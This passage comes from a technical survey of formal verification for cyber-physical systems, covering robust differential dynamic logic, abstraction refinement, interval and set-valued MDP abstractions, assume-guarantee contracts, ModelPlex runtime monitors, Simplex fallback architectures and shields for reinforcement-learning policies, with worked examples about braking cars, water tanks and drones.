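"Impossible" is an exact proof that the modelled car does not crash. "Possible if loosened" proves only that the gap shrinks to a centimetre or less at some moment, so the car may crash or may stop a millimetre short. The engineer can treat this answer as a warning that the margin is too small, or rerun the solver with a smaller δ. With δ set to a tenth of a millimetre, the solver has to answer "impossible" for the car that starts at 40.001 metres.

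The method turns the whole formula into one number. "There exists" becomes a maximum over the variable's range and "for all" a minimum, while "or" becomes the larger of two numbers and "and" the smaller. In the example, the number is minus the smallest gap, and a collision occurs exactly when the number is at least zero. A computer can calculate the number to any precision, but in general it may never determine whether the number is exactly zero. Allowing a tolerance of δ makes this unnecessary. The computer calculates the number to within δ/4 and answers "impossible" if the result is below −δ/2, because the true number must then be negative. Otherwise, the true number is above −δ, so the loosened constraint can be satisfied.

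Real arithmetic could settle this example exactly. The method is more useful for formulas with sines, exponentials or solutions of differential equations, where exact truth can be undecidable. For a hybrid system, a formula can describe all runs with up to, say, 20 switches, so an answer of "impossible" rules out a crash only in those runs.

A user also has to trust the solver's numerical code. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (Platzer and Qian, 2025) showed that dL can prove the necessary approximations from one finite list of axioms. The list covers every function that polynomial differential equations define, including sine and the exponential. A solver built on these axioms could give a checkable proof with its answer.

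*Quasi-decidability* is a different compromise. A problem is quasi-decidable if some algorithm gives the exact answer for every robust input but may run forever on the others. For the braking car, such an algorithm would finish at 39 and 40.001 metres but might not at exactly 40. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) cites a 2014 proof by Ratschan that safety is quasi-decidable for nonlinear hybrid systems. The paper's own approach also keeps exact answers but restricts what a modeller can write.

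### Robust dL

Formulas in *robust dL* have the same meaning as in dL, but conditions to be established must use strict inequalities (> or <), and assumptions must use weak ones (≥ or ≤). A test inside a diamond must be established, because ⟨?*Q*⟩*P* means that *Q* and *P* are both true. A test inside a box is an assumption, because [?*Q*]*P* means that *Q* implies *P*.

The claim −*x*² ≥ *x*² breaks this rule because it is true only if *x* is exactly 0, and any change to *x*, however small, makes it false. The claim −*x*² > *x*² satisfies the rule but is never true.

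An equality is equivalent to two weak inequalities, so a program inside a diamond cannot contain the test ?*x* = *v*. The modeller can write ?(*v* − 0.1 < *x* < *v* + 0.1) instead. A real controller could not do better, since confirming that two real numbers are equal would require checking infinitely many decimal places. Abou El Wafa and Platzer argue that the restriction matters little in practice, but modellers still have to apply it carefully. For instance, the car program in dL limits its motion to *v* ≥ 0. Changing this to *v* > 0 would prevent a stationary car from ever moving off, so the modeller would need something like *v* > −0.01.

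The main theorem is that every true robust reachability claim has a proof in dL. One such claim is that from any starting distance between 50 and 100 metres, a car can reach a state where it is within two metres of a line and travelling at less than 0.1 metres per second. The program may run for any length of time and repeat its loop any number of times, but "for all" must range over a bounded interval that includes its endpoints. Unlike dL's relative completeness, the theorem does not depend on an *oracle*, a supply of true axioms that no algorithm could produce. Abou El Wafa and Platzer had already proved a similar result for differential equations alone in 2025.

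### Why every true claim has a proof

A set is *open* if, from every point in it, a small enough move in any direction stays inside the set. The numbers greater than 1 form an open set, but the numbers greater than or equal to 1 do not, because any move down from 1 leaves the set. Abou El Wafa and Platzer proved that the states in which a robust reachability claim is true always form an open set.

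This room allows a proof to replace exact objects with ones that can be written down. If some real number satisfies a strict condition, so does a nearby fraction. For example, 1.45 satisfies *x*² > 2 and 0 < *x* < 1.5, whereas only the irrational number √2 satisfies *x*² = 2 in that range. Similarly, a proof can replace continuous motion with many small straight steps and track the accumulated error. If the true motion reaches an open target, a sufficiently accurate approximation also reaches it, by a margin larger than the error.

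Loops need a second idea, *compactness*. For ordinary real variables, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. If a collection of open sets covers a compact set, finitely many of them are enough to cover it.

Suppose a loop doubles *x* in each round, and a prover must show that every starting value from 0.001 to 1 can reach *x* > 1. Each starting value reaches the target after some number of rounds, and the same number works for all values close enough to it. These neighbourhoods are open and cover the range, so finitely many of them cover it, and the largest of their round counts works for every starting value. Here that count is ten, since 0.001 × 2¹⁰ = 1.024, so the prover can replace the unlimited loop with one of at most ten rounds.

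If the range were 0 < *x* ≤ 1, every starting value would still reach the target, but values closer to 0 would need more rounds, so no fixed number of rounds would be enough for all of them. Robust dL does not allow this claim, because its assumptions must use weak inequalities. The modeller would have to write 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, which makes the claim false, because doubling 0 gives 0.

After these replacements, only real arithmetic is left, and that is decidable.

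### Claims that a bad state is never reached

If a car can crash in a robust way, the theorem guarantees a proof that it can. "The car never crashes" is a box claim, which the theorem covers only if the program has no loops and its motion stays within fixed limits of space and time. A single braking manoeuvre can meet these conditions. The prover turns the box claim into a reachability claim, in which the car stays safe for ten seconds if and only if it can reach the ten-second mark without leaving the safe region first.

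The theorem could not cover all box claims with loops. The formula [*x* := 0; (*x* := *x* + 1)\*]*P* means that *P* is true of every whole number. Matiyasevich's theorem, a result about whole-number equations, implies that no algorithm can confirm every true claim of this form. Strict inequalities do not help, because different whole numbers already differ by at least 1.

The theorem also does not provide a way to reject every false claim, because the search for a proof of a false claim may never end. Abou El Wafa and Platzer show how to decide some bounded claims by searching for two proofs at once, one of the claim and one of a strict version of its opposite. For *x* > 0, the strict opposite is *x* < 0, and neither is true when *x* is 0. One search is certain to finish only if the theorem covers both claims and one of them is true, which is generally hard to know beforehand. The theorem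 does not cover the opposite of a reachability claim with an unlimited loop, because that opposite is a box claim about every number of rounds.

Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, extended the approach to the safety of systems with loops, provided they have a suitable invariant. Earlier completeness results required some distance between the starting states and the unsafe ones. That requirement rules out most invariants, because each pass through the loop may start anywhere in the invariant set, including on its edge. Platzer and Qian let a system start on the edge if it is strictly inside the set at every later moment.

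In the example, a cart must stay between −2 and 2 on a line. The controller chooses a velocity between −1 and 1 at least every half second. It must choose −1 if the cart's position is 1 or more, and 1 if the position is −1 or less. The invariant is that the cart's position and velocity both stay between −2 and 2. A cart at exactly −2 is on the edge, but it moves inwards at once.

Platzer and Qian proved that dL can prove every true claim of this kind about polynomial differential equations, within bounded regions and over a bounded time. So if each round of a loop robustly preserves the invariant, dL can prove the system safe for any number of rounds. A computer could in principle find such an invariant by trying every formula, but a safe system may not have one.

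The braking car's invariant, *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*), is not robust under the new definition. If the car has no margin left, braking keeps the margin at exactly zero, so the car stays on the invariant's boundary. dL can still prove this invariant. Robustness guarantees that a proof exists, but many claims that aren't robust also have proofs.

### How long the algorithms take

Allowing a tolerance can greatly reduce worst-case complexity. Gao and colleagues showed that the problem with tolerance is NP-complete if a formula asks only whether suitable values exist within bounded ranges and uses functions such as sine and the exponential. With neither the tolerance nor the bounded ranges, it is undecidable. If the formula can also use solutions of well-behaved differential equations and any mixture of "for all" and "there exists", the problem with tolerance is PSPACE-complete.

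The computation needed to verify a robust system depends on how much noise the system can tolerate. Blanc and Bournez proved that reachability is in PSPACE if the number of digits of precision that matter grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the length of the runs that matter grows polynomially, reachability is in P. A system that is robust only to extremely small noise can still take a great deal of computation to check.

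No computable limit exists on how long a proof search in robust dL may take, even for true claims. A robust program can simulate a two-counter machine with whole-number counters and tests such as *x* > 1/2, so a computable limit would solve the halting problem. The arithmetic at the end of the search contains no "for all" or "there exists", so it takes singly exponential time rather than the usual doubly exponential time. Abou El Wafa and Platzer suggest adding the search to KeYmaera X but report no experiments, so its speed in practice is unknown.

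## When can a simpler model stand in for a richer one?

Even when a proof about a detailed model exists, it may take too long to find. An engineer can instead check an *abstraction*, a simpler model that stands in for the detailed one. The two models must be related in a way that ensures safety results for the simple model also hold for the detailed one. The model with one-second steps didn't meet this requirement, because it left out the crash of two cars at a crossroads.

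### Matching every behaviour

An abstraction is *sound* if every behaviour of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simple one. The usual way to establish this is a *simulation*, which pairs detailed states with simple states so that:

- every starting state of the detailed model has a partner among the starting states of the simple one
- whenever the detailed model can move from *x* to *x*′, each partner of *x* can move to some partner of *x*′
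- every partner of a bad state is also bad.

If the detailed model had a run that ended in a crash, we could match it move by move with a run of the simple model that ends in a bad state. So if the simple model has no such run, the detailed model is safe.

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) gives a small example in which each step squares a number between 0 and 1. The abstraction divides this range into five cells and allows a move from one cell to another if at least one number in the first has its square in the second.

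| Cell | Numbers | Their squares | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.04 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | 4, 5 |

Suppose the system starts in cell 4, and cell 5 is unsafe. The table contains no path from cell 4 to cell 5, so the system stays safe for any number of steps, whichever number in cell 4 it starts from.

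Now suppose the system starts between 0.6 and 0.62, and cell 3 is unsafe. The check fails because the abstraction can move from cell 4 to cell 3. But the real system always moves to cell 2 from these starting values, since 0.62² is 0.3844. The failure is a *spurious counterexample*. It occurs because the real system can move to cell 3 from 0.7, which is also in cell 4, and the abstraction treats 0.7 and 0.61 as the same state.

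Any LTL requirement carries over in the same way as safety, because it has to hold on every run. "The car could still reach a lay-by" does not carry over, because the route may exist only in the abstraction. Samari and colleagues similarly note that when designing a controller with a merely sound abstraction, a failed search doesn't show that the real system has no controller.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

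Very small cells would remove many spurious counterexamples, but most of them would be wasted on regions that don't matter to the proof. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues proposed a more economical method in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). It starts with a coarse abstraction and repeats these steps:

1. Search the abstraction for a path to a bad state. If there is none, the system is safe.
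2. Follow the path in the detailed model, keeping track of all the detailed states that could have followed it so far.
3. If some detailed state gets to the end of the path, report a real failure.
4. If no states are left at some point, the path is spurious. Split a cell so that the path disappears, and start again.

In the squaring example, the set of possible numbers begins as 0.6 to 0.62 and becomes 0.36 to 0.3844. None of these numbers are in cell 3, so one step is enough to show that the path is spurious. Showing this can take more steps, as in an example from *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), where the set is empty by the sixth step.

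We can also use logic to choose where to split the cell, as *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains. Here, "*x* is at most 0.62" contradicts "*x*² is at least 0.4". An *interpolant* is a statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both. One interpolant is "*x* is below 0.63", since 0.63² is 0.3969, which is less than 0.4. If we split cell 4 at 0.63, its lower part leads only to cell 2 and then to cell 1, so one extra cell is enough to prove safety. In general, a refinement removes one spurious path and may leave others of different lengths for later rounds.

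Clarke and colleagues tested their method on designs including a Fujitsu circuit with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the circuit could have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The method is now common in software verification too. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes a tool that lets users swap the component that handles each step.

If the detailed model is finite, the loop must end, because each round splits a cell and a finite set of states can be split only finitely many times. The loop runs forever on some rectangular automata, because if it always ended, it would decide reachability, which is undecidable for them.

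Loops in the abstraction can make a check fail even when the system meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that a number starting in cell 4 eventually falls below 0.6. The abstraction can stay in cell 4 forever, so the check fails. A number can actually move from cell 4 to itself once, since 0.79² is about 0.62, but not twice, because 0.8⁴ is only about 0.41. The *Pragmatic Guide* allows a modeller to delete such a loop after certifying this kind of limit directly, without splitting any cells.

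### How many cells accuracy requires

The number of grid cells grows as quickly with dimension here as it does in checking supermartingale certificates. With 100 cells per axis, a two-dimensional grid has 10⁴ cells and a six-dimensional grid has 10¹². A drone needs six dimensions for its position and velocity alone. A computer that handled a million cells per second would take almost 12 days to visit every cell in the six-dimensional grid once.

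Varying the sizes and shapes of cells can reduce the number needed, but only so far. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer found a limit by treating abstraction as lossy compression, like storing a photograph in a smaller file. The cell that contains the starting state is the compressed message, and the abstract runs from that cell are the reconstruction. The error is the largest mean squared distance between the true run and any of these abstract runs, averaged over all starting states.

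The paper's main theorem gives a minimum error for any abstraction with a given number of cells. In a simplified version, an abstraction of a system with *n* variables needs at least *C*/δⁿ cells to keep the error, measured as a distance, within δ. The constant *C* depends on the system and on the length of the runs. Halving δ therefore multiplies the minimum number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for a system with six variables.

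Longer runs can also require more cells. Suppose each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that small differences also double. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer calculated the smallest possible error for this system exactly. By their formula, keeping δ at 0.01 takes about 640 cells for runs of five values and about 14,300 for runs of ten. If a system instead settles towards a fixed point, the same number of cells can stay accurate however long the run lasts.

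Uniform grids may be far from the best possible abstractions. On a system with three variables, their error was generally about 100 times the theoretical minimum. If that minimum is achievable, an abstraction with about a thousandth as many cells could be as accurate as a uniform grid.

The theorem covers only deterministic systems without control inputs, and it concerns average accuracy over the whole space. A particular safety claim may need much less detail. Two cells, one on each side of 0.8, are enough to prove that squaring never takes a number from below 0.8 to 0.8 or above. An invariant is in effect a two-cell abstraction, so an engineer who finds one can verify systems too large for any grid.

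### From a random system to an interval MDP

When the detailed model includes chance, the abstraction must also track probabilities. Suppose a drone is *x* metres to one side of its planned path. Each second, it moves one metre closer with probability 0.7, or a gust pushes it half a metre further away with probability 0.3. It is back on its path when *x* is below 1, and it hits a wall when *x* reaches 3. We can group the values of *x* into four cells: "path" (below 1), "near" (1 to 2), "far" (2 to 3) and "wall" (3 or more).

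From anywhere in "near", a correction takes the drone to "path". A gust takes it to somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, which could be in "near" or "far" depending on its exact position. The abstraction doesn't know that position, so it can only give a range for each of these probabilities:

| From | To path | To near | To far | To wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
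| Far | 0 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

This is an *interval MDP*, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within given intervals. The probabilities in each row must still add up to one. The same construction works for continuous noise if we divide the noise into pieces with known probabilities. The lower bound on the probability of reaching a target cell is the total probability of the pieces that always lead into it, and the upper bound is the total probability of the pieces that can lead into it.

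A guarantee has to hold for the worst probabilities in the intervals. Let *p* be the lowest possible chance of returning to the path from "near", and *q* the lowest from "far". The worst result of a gust is always to move to the cell further out, so

*p* = 0.7 + 0.3*q* and *q* = 0.7*p* + 0.3 × 0.

The solution is *p* = 0.7/0.79 ≈ 0.886 and *q* ≈ 0.620. In the best case, a gust always leaves the drone in the same cell, so the drone is certain to return eventually and both upper bounds are 1.

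To find the lower bounds for larger models, a computer starts with 1 for the goal and 0 for every other cell, then repeatedly recalculates each cell's worst case from the previous values. In this example, the value for "near" is 0.7 after one round, 0.847 after three and 0.878 after five. If the controller has several actions, the computer picks the one with the best worst case in each round.

The true chance of returning is between 0.969 and 0.991 from "near", and between 0.678 and 0.897 from "far", so the bounds are correct but loose. Half-metre cells would remove the uncertainty, because each gust would move the drone exactly one cell outwards. Most systems don't fit a grid so neatly. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) constructs a system and a simple task for which a uniform grid gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 from some starting state. As in the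 drone example, this happens because the possible next states extend over more than one cell.

### Tighter abstractions with the same cells

An interval MDP also loses information about how its probabilities are connected. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells in a row and five equally likely pieces of noise. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on. The fifth always leads to cell 5 or 6, so the chance of landing in one of those two cells is at least 1/5. But the interval MDP has a lower bound of 0 for each cell, because every piece could lead to the other cell in its pair. It therefore allows probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for the first three cells and zero for the rest. If cells 5 and 6 are the goal, it cannot be used to prove that the system has any chance of reaching the goal in one step.

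Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this with a *set-valued MDP*, in which each piece of noise has a known probability and leads to a set of cells. Only the choice of cell within that set is uncertain. They proved that, for the same cells and noise pieces, its bounds are never looser than those of an interval MDP. To calculate the worst case, the computer only has to find the lowest value in each set and average these values, weighted by the known probabilities.

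| System | Cells | Average gap between bounds: interval MDP | Set-valued MDP | Solving time: interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 17 min | 4 min |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 7 min | 24 min |
| Temperatures in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1 min | 7 min |

For the four rooms, the average lower bound on success rose from 0.857 to 0.975, a large improvement for a few minutes of computing. Nearly all simulated runs succeeded. But the grid has only 12 cells per room, and ten rooms at the same resolution would still require a combined grid of about 62 billion cells.

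Storing the probabilities for each variable separately also saves memory. An interval MDP with κ cells on each of *n* axes needs up to 2κ²ⁿ numbers per action, because it stores two bounds for every pair of cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 2*n*κⁿ⁺¹. With 100 cells per axis, the requirement falls from 200 million numbers to 4 million in two dimensions. In six dimensions, it falls from 2 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10¹⁵, which would still take up about ten petabytes.

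This *factored* abstraction requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others. The chance that a robot lands in a given square is then the chance of the right east–west position times the chance of the right north–south position. The method does not directly cover gusts that push the robot diagonally, although a change of coordinates sometimes helps.

### Abstractions learned from data

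Nazeri and colleagues also assume that the equations of motion are unknown, so they estimate the probabilities from recorded moves. Each move starts from one point in a cell, but the abstraction has to cover every point. So they enlarge each observed result into a box that contains the results from all other points in the cell under the same noise. This requires a known limit on how much nearby states can diverge in one step. They then count how many boxes lie inside each target interval and how many touch it. These counts give lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the interval, which they widen to allow for sampling error.

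In the largest test, a robot with four variables has to reach a target area, and the grid has 810,000 cells. The ordinary interval MDP ran out of memory, while the factored one needed 3.4 gigabytes. The factored model's lower bound on the chance of success rose from 50.2 per cent with 1,000 samples for each cell and action to 86.8 per cent with 25,000.

The robot's 86.8 per cent is a weaker kind of guarantee than the drone's 0.886, because it holds with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the drone's figure follows from its model by arithmetic. If many teams repeated the robot procedure with new data, at least 95 per cent of them would get a sound abstraction. The others might get one that greatly overstates the chance of success, and they could not tell from the result. Samari and colleagues emphasise that the two probabilities have different sources. The 86.8 per cent describes random events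 while the robot moves, and the 95 per cent describes luck in collecting the data.

Bounds estimated from samples must be looser when many of them have to hold at once. Suppose none of 1,000 samples enters some interval. For that interval alone, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true probability is below 0.3 per cent. But the robot's abstraction contains about two billion bounds, and for 95 per cent confidence in all of them at once, the limit rises to about 2.4 per cent. No upper bound is zero, so the abstraction can't rule out a crash at the next step. The lower bound on the probability of avoiding crashes forever would therefore be zero, even for a perfectly safe robot.

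The amount of data is also a problem. The largest test used about 180 billion one-second moves, with nine actions and 25,000 samples for each cell and action. A real robot would need almost 6,000 years to make that many moves. Nazeri and colleagues simulated them using equations hidden from the learning method, so their guarantee covers only the simulated robot.

Samari and colleagues compare other ways to extend a result from samples to unseen states. The *scenario approach* finds a solution that meets the required conditions at randomly chosen states. For a certificate with ten adjustable coefficients, about 6,800 samples are enough to conclude, with a one in ten billion chance of error, that the conditions fail on at most 1 per cent of states. Reducing that 1 per cent to one in a million would take about 68 million samples. Even then, the remaining failures could be in the states that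 the controller takes the system to.

Further assumptions can remove this gap. If samples cover the whole space, the conditions hold at each sample with some margin, and the conditions can't change too sharply between samples, then they hold everywhere. For a deterministic system, this is a proof with no confidence level, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Knowing the form of the equations helps much more. For a linear system with six variables and two inputs, a single run of eight steps can determine the behaviour exactly if the measurements are noise-free and the inputs vary enough.

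A guarantee based on past data can become outdated if the system keeps learning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The paper proposes estimating the abstraction's error separately for each region and updating the estimates as the robot explores, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it. Current estimates are often too static for this because they rely on the data distribution staying the same or on the robot having already explored everywhere.

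## How can one design use several modelling languages?

Engineers can also use a detailed model and a simple one for different tasks. For the car, they could tune the controller in a simulator with random friction, worn tyres and a noisy radar, and use a small dL model of position, speed and braking to support the safety proof. The aircraft system ACAS X is a real example. Its designers used a probabilistic model to optimise its advice, and other researchers used a hybrid model to analyse it.

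An inaccurate simulator may make the car drive badly, but it does not affect the safety proof, which is about the small model. The proof applies to the real car only if an argument links the small model to the controller and to the road. That argument can use refinement, contracts between components, or monitoring during operation.

### Refinement

A concrete controller *refines* an abstract one if it does only what the abstract one allows. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses an extension of dL that can state this as a formula. The formula α ≤ β means that β can reach every state that α can reach from the current one. If β is safe and α ≤ β, then α is safe too.

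The abstract car in the dL proof may accelerate only if condition *C* holds. Suppose the real controller uses a cruder rule, accelerating only if the speed is at most 20 metres per second and at least 43 metres remain, and otherwise braking. With the earlier values (*b* = 5, *A* = 2 and *T* = 0.1), *C* never requires more than 42.8 metres at these speeds, so the crude rule implies *C*. Once the prover has checked this implication, it can use a general theorem to replace *C* with the new test in the loop without repeating the rest of the safety proof.

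As with any sound abstraction, only claims about every run carry over, so engineers have to prove separately that the car can get anywhere.

Small edits can also break refinement in unexpected ways. Prebet and Platzer consider adding ?*x* = 0; *x* := 1 to a program that doesn't otherwise use *x*. If *x* starts at 0, the test passes the first time and *x* becomes 1. Inside a loop, the test then fails in the second round, so the edited program has no runs longer than one round. A safety proof for the edited program would not cover what the original program does after the first round.

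### Contracts between components

Different teams often build different parts of a system and model them in different languages. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A radar's contract might guarantee errors of at most one metre if the rain is not too heavy. The controller's contract could assume that bound and guarantee that the car stops before the line. The radar team can then use a statistical model of radio signals and the controller team can use dL, as long as both teams mean the same thing by "an error of one metre".

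This becomes risky when components rely on each other. Suppose two automated cars drive side by side, and each guarantees to stay in its lane if the other does. If they swerve into each other at the same moment, neither has broken its contract, because each car's assumption was false. *Composing Specifications*, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, notes that reasoning from such mutually dependent guarantees is circular and not always valid.

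In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport later strengthened the contract so that the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Both cars must then be in their lanes at the first step. If both have stayed in their lanes up to some step, they must both stay in them at the next, so neither can ever leave. This argument doesn't work for promises that something will eventually happen. If two drivers at a narrow bridge each promise to cross eventually provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking a promise.

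Continuous time has no next step, so two variables can leave zero together even if each stays at zero for as long as the other does. Suppose *x* and *y* start at zero, *x* grows at rate √*y*, and *y* grows at rate √*x*. Both can stay at zero, but both can also grow as *t*²/4, with no first moment at which either is above zero. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that the ordinary definition of meeting a contract is enough when one component feeds the next in a chain, but generally not when components form a feedback loop, for which it introduces a stronger definition.

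Contracts can also contain assumptions that contradict each other, which makes any guarantee vacuously true. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (2015), about software for small drones, describes a tool that checks for this by inserting a false claim after each assumption and trying to prove it. If the proof succeeds, no execution gets past that assumption, and the tool warns the user.

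Contracts are harder to write for learned components. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a vision system that outputs a label such as "pedestrian" also report its uncertainty, the time and place to which the label applies, and the conditions under which the system is expected to be reliable. It should also be able to output "unknown". They stress that a contract for such a component documents what engineers expect of it but does not guarantee that it meets those expectations.

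### Deriving a monitor from a model

Nobody can prove that the real car refines its dL model, because nobody has an exact model of the physical world. But a computer can check during each trip whether the car has so far behaved as the model allows. ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, derives the condition to check from the dL model.

In their water tank, the controller picks a flow *f* between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *x* is the level, *m* the maximum and ε the longest time between readings. Let *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ be the new level, the chosen flow and the time since the last reading. The derivation has four steps:

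1. Write the question "can the model get from the old reading to the new one?" as the diamond formula ⟨tank⟩(*x* = *x*⁺ ∧ *f* = *f*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺).
2. Replace the loop with a single round, since the monitor will run in every round.
3. Take the program apart with the rules of dL. The free choice of flow becomes "there exists a flow *f*", the test becomes a condition on *f*, and the differential equation becomes its solution, *x* + *ft*.
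4. Substitute *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ for the unknown flow and time, and use quantifier elimination to remove any remaining "for all".

What is left is ordinary arithmetic:

−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺, 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε, *x* ≥ 0, *x*⁺ ≥ 0.

These conditions are false for some readings, so the prover can't establish them in advance. The monitor checks them during operation, which completes the proof for that run. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive readings passes the check, the system is safe at each reading.

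Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9, and the controller runs every two seconds, so the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. A *controller monitor* rejects a command of 0.8 before it reaches the valve. If the command is 0.4 and the level after two seconds is 9.9 instead of the predicted 9.8, a *model monitor* detects that the tank is not behaving as modelled.

Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would detect the problem too late. Even a model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, so ModelPlex adds a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether any deviation up to a stated limit could make the system unsafe before the next check. No monitor can guarantee safety if deviations have no limit.

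Real sensor readings would rarely satisfy *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ exactly, so the model needs some tolerance. The highest safe command falls from 0.5 to about 0.4 if the level reading can be wrong by 0.1 litres, the flow can exceed the command by 10 per cent, and the clock can run 1 per cent slow. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

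Mitsch and Platzer automatically generated controller monitors for the tank, a cruise controller, a speed-limit system and a ground robot. Generating them took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds, and the monitor formulas contain 12 to 163 operators, so they are quick to evaluate. In a simulation of the tank, the controller monitor detected an unsafe command. Later, an unexpected inflow of 0.05 began while the commands were still acceptable. The controller monitor could not detect the inflow, but the model monitor did, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

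### Switching to a fallback

The *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, combines an unverified advanced controller with a simpler, verified baseline controller. A decision module chooses between them. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains, the baseline must be able to keep the system safe starting from any *recoverable* state. The decision module commonly shrinks the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step, and switches to the baseline once the system leaves this smaller set. For the car, the recoverable states are those that satisfy the braking invariant, and the condition *C* describes the smaller set.

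ModelPlex can use the same arrangement. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), it differs in that its monitors come with proofs and check the physics as well as the controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts so systems built from several components can use unverified controllers and still keep their guarantees.

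The fallback can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses to stop aircraft from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a disagreement about whether engineers must verify the fallback beforehand, and reports that formal guarantees are possible either way. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues use checks during operation instead of verifying the fallback beforehand. A car could similarly accelerate only after computing a plan for stopping afterwards and checking that the plan is safe. If the next check fails, it can follow the previous plan. Mehmood and colleagues' method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural-network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

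### Shields for learned policies

A *shield* restricts a policy to safe actions while the policy is still learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment determines the next observation and the policy chooses an action. An algorithm finds every state from which the policy can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of this set.

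In one example, a 100-litre tank fills at 1 to 2 litres per second when its valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must not exceed 99. The shield does not account for the heater's energy use, which the policy learns to minimise. The game has only 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

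In a driving simulation, the policy with a shield never crashed, while the policy without one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded policies also learned faster in the driving and tank tests, but not in a submarine game.

These guarantees hold only if the coarse model covers everything that can happen. If the surroundings do something the model excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is logically consistent, since the shield guarantees safety only in worlds that fit the model. It would be a bad choice for a real car, and a designer should instead add a monitor that switches to a fallback when this happens.

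A shield can also allow a small risk. Suppose the limit on the chance of a crash is 1 per cent, and an action may lead to a patch of ice where the chance of a crash is 5 per cent. If the chance of hitting the ice is 10 per cent, the action carries a 0.5 per cent risk, and the shield can allow it. But if that 10 per cent is an estimate from a few trips, the true figure might be 30 per cent, which would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent, above the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the worst probability consistent with the data.

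They compared the two approaches in simulated tasks, including versions of Pac-Man. With small to moderate samples, shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it. The robust shields earned lower rewards when data were scarce, and for one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build one. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes per run, averaged over three runs, so the accompanying theorem is stronger evidence. It guarantees safety with a chosen confidence, which was 95 per cent in these tests.

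### Failures at the joints

A design can be unsafe even when every component is correct. The simplest cause is that two components use different units. If the radar reports 100 feet and the controller reads it as 100 metres, the controller will accelerate with about 30 metres left. Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to specify units, coordinate systems and time periods.

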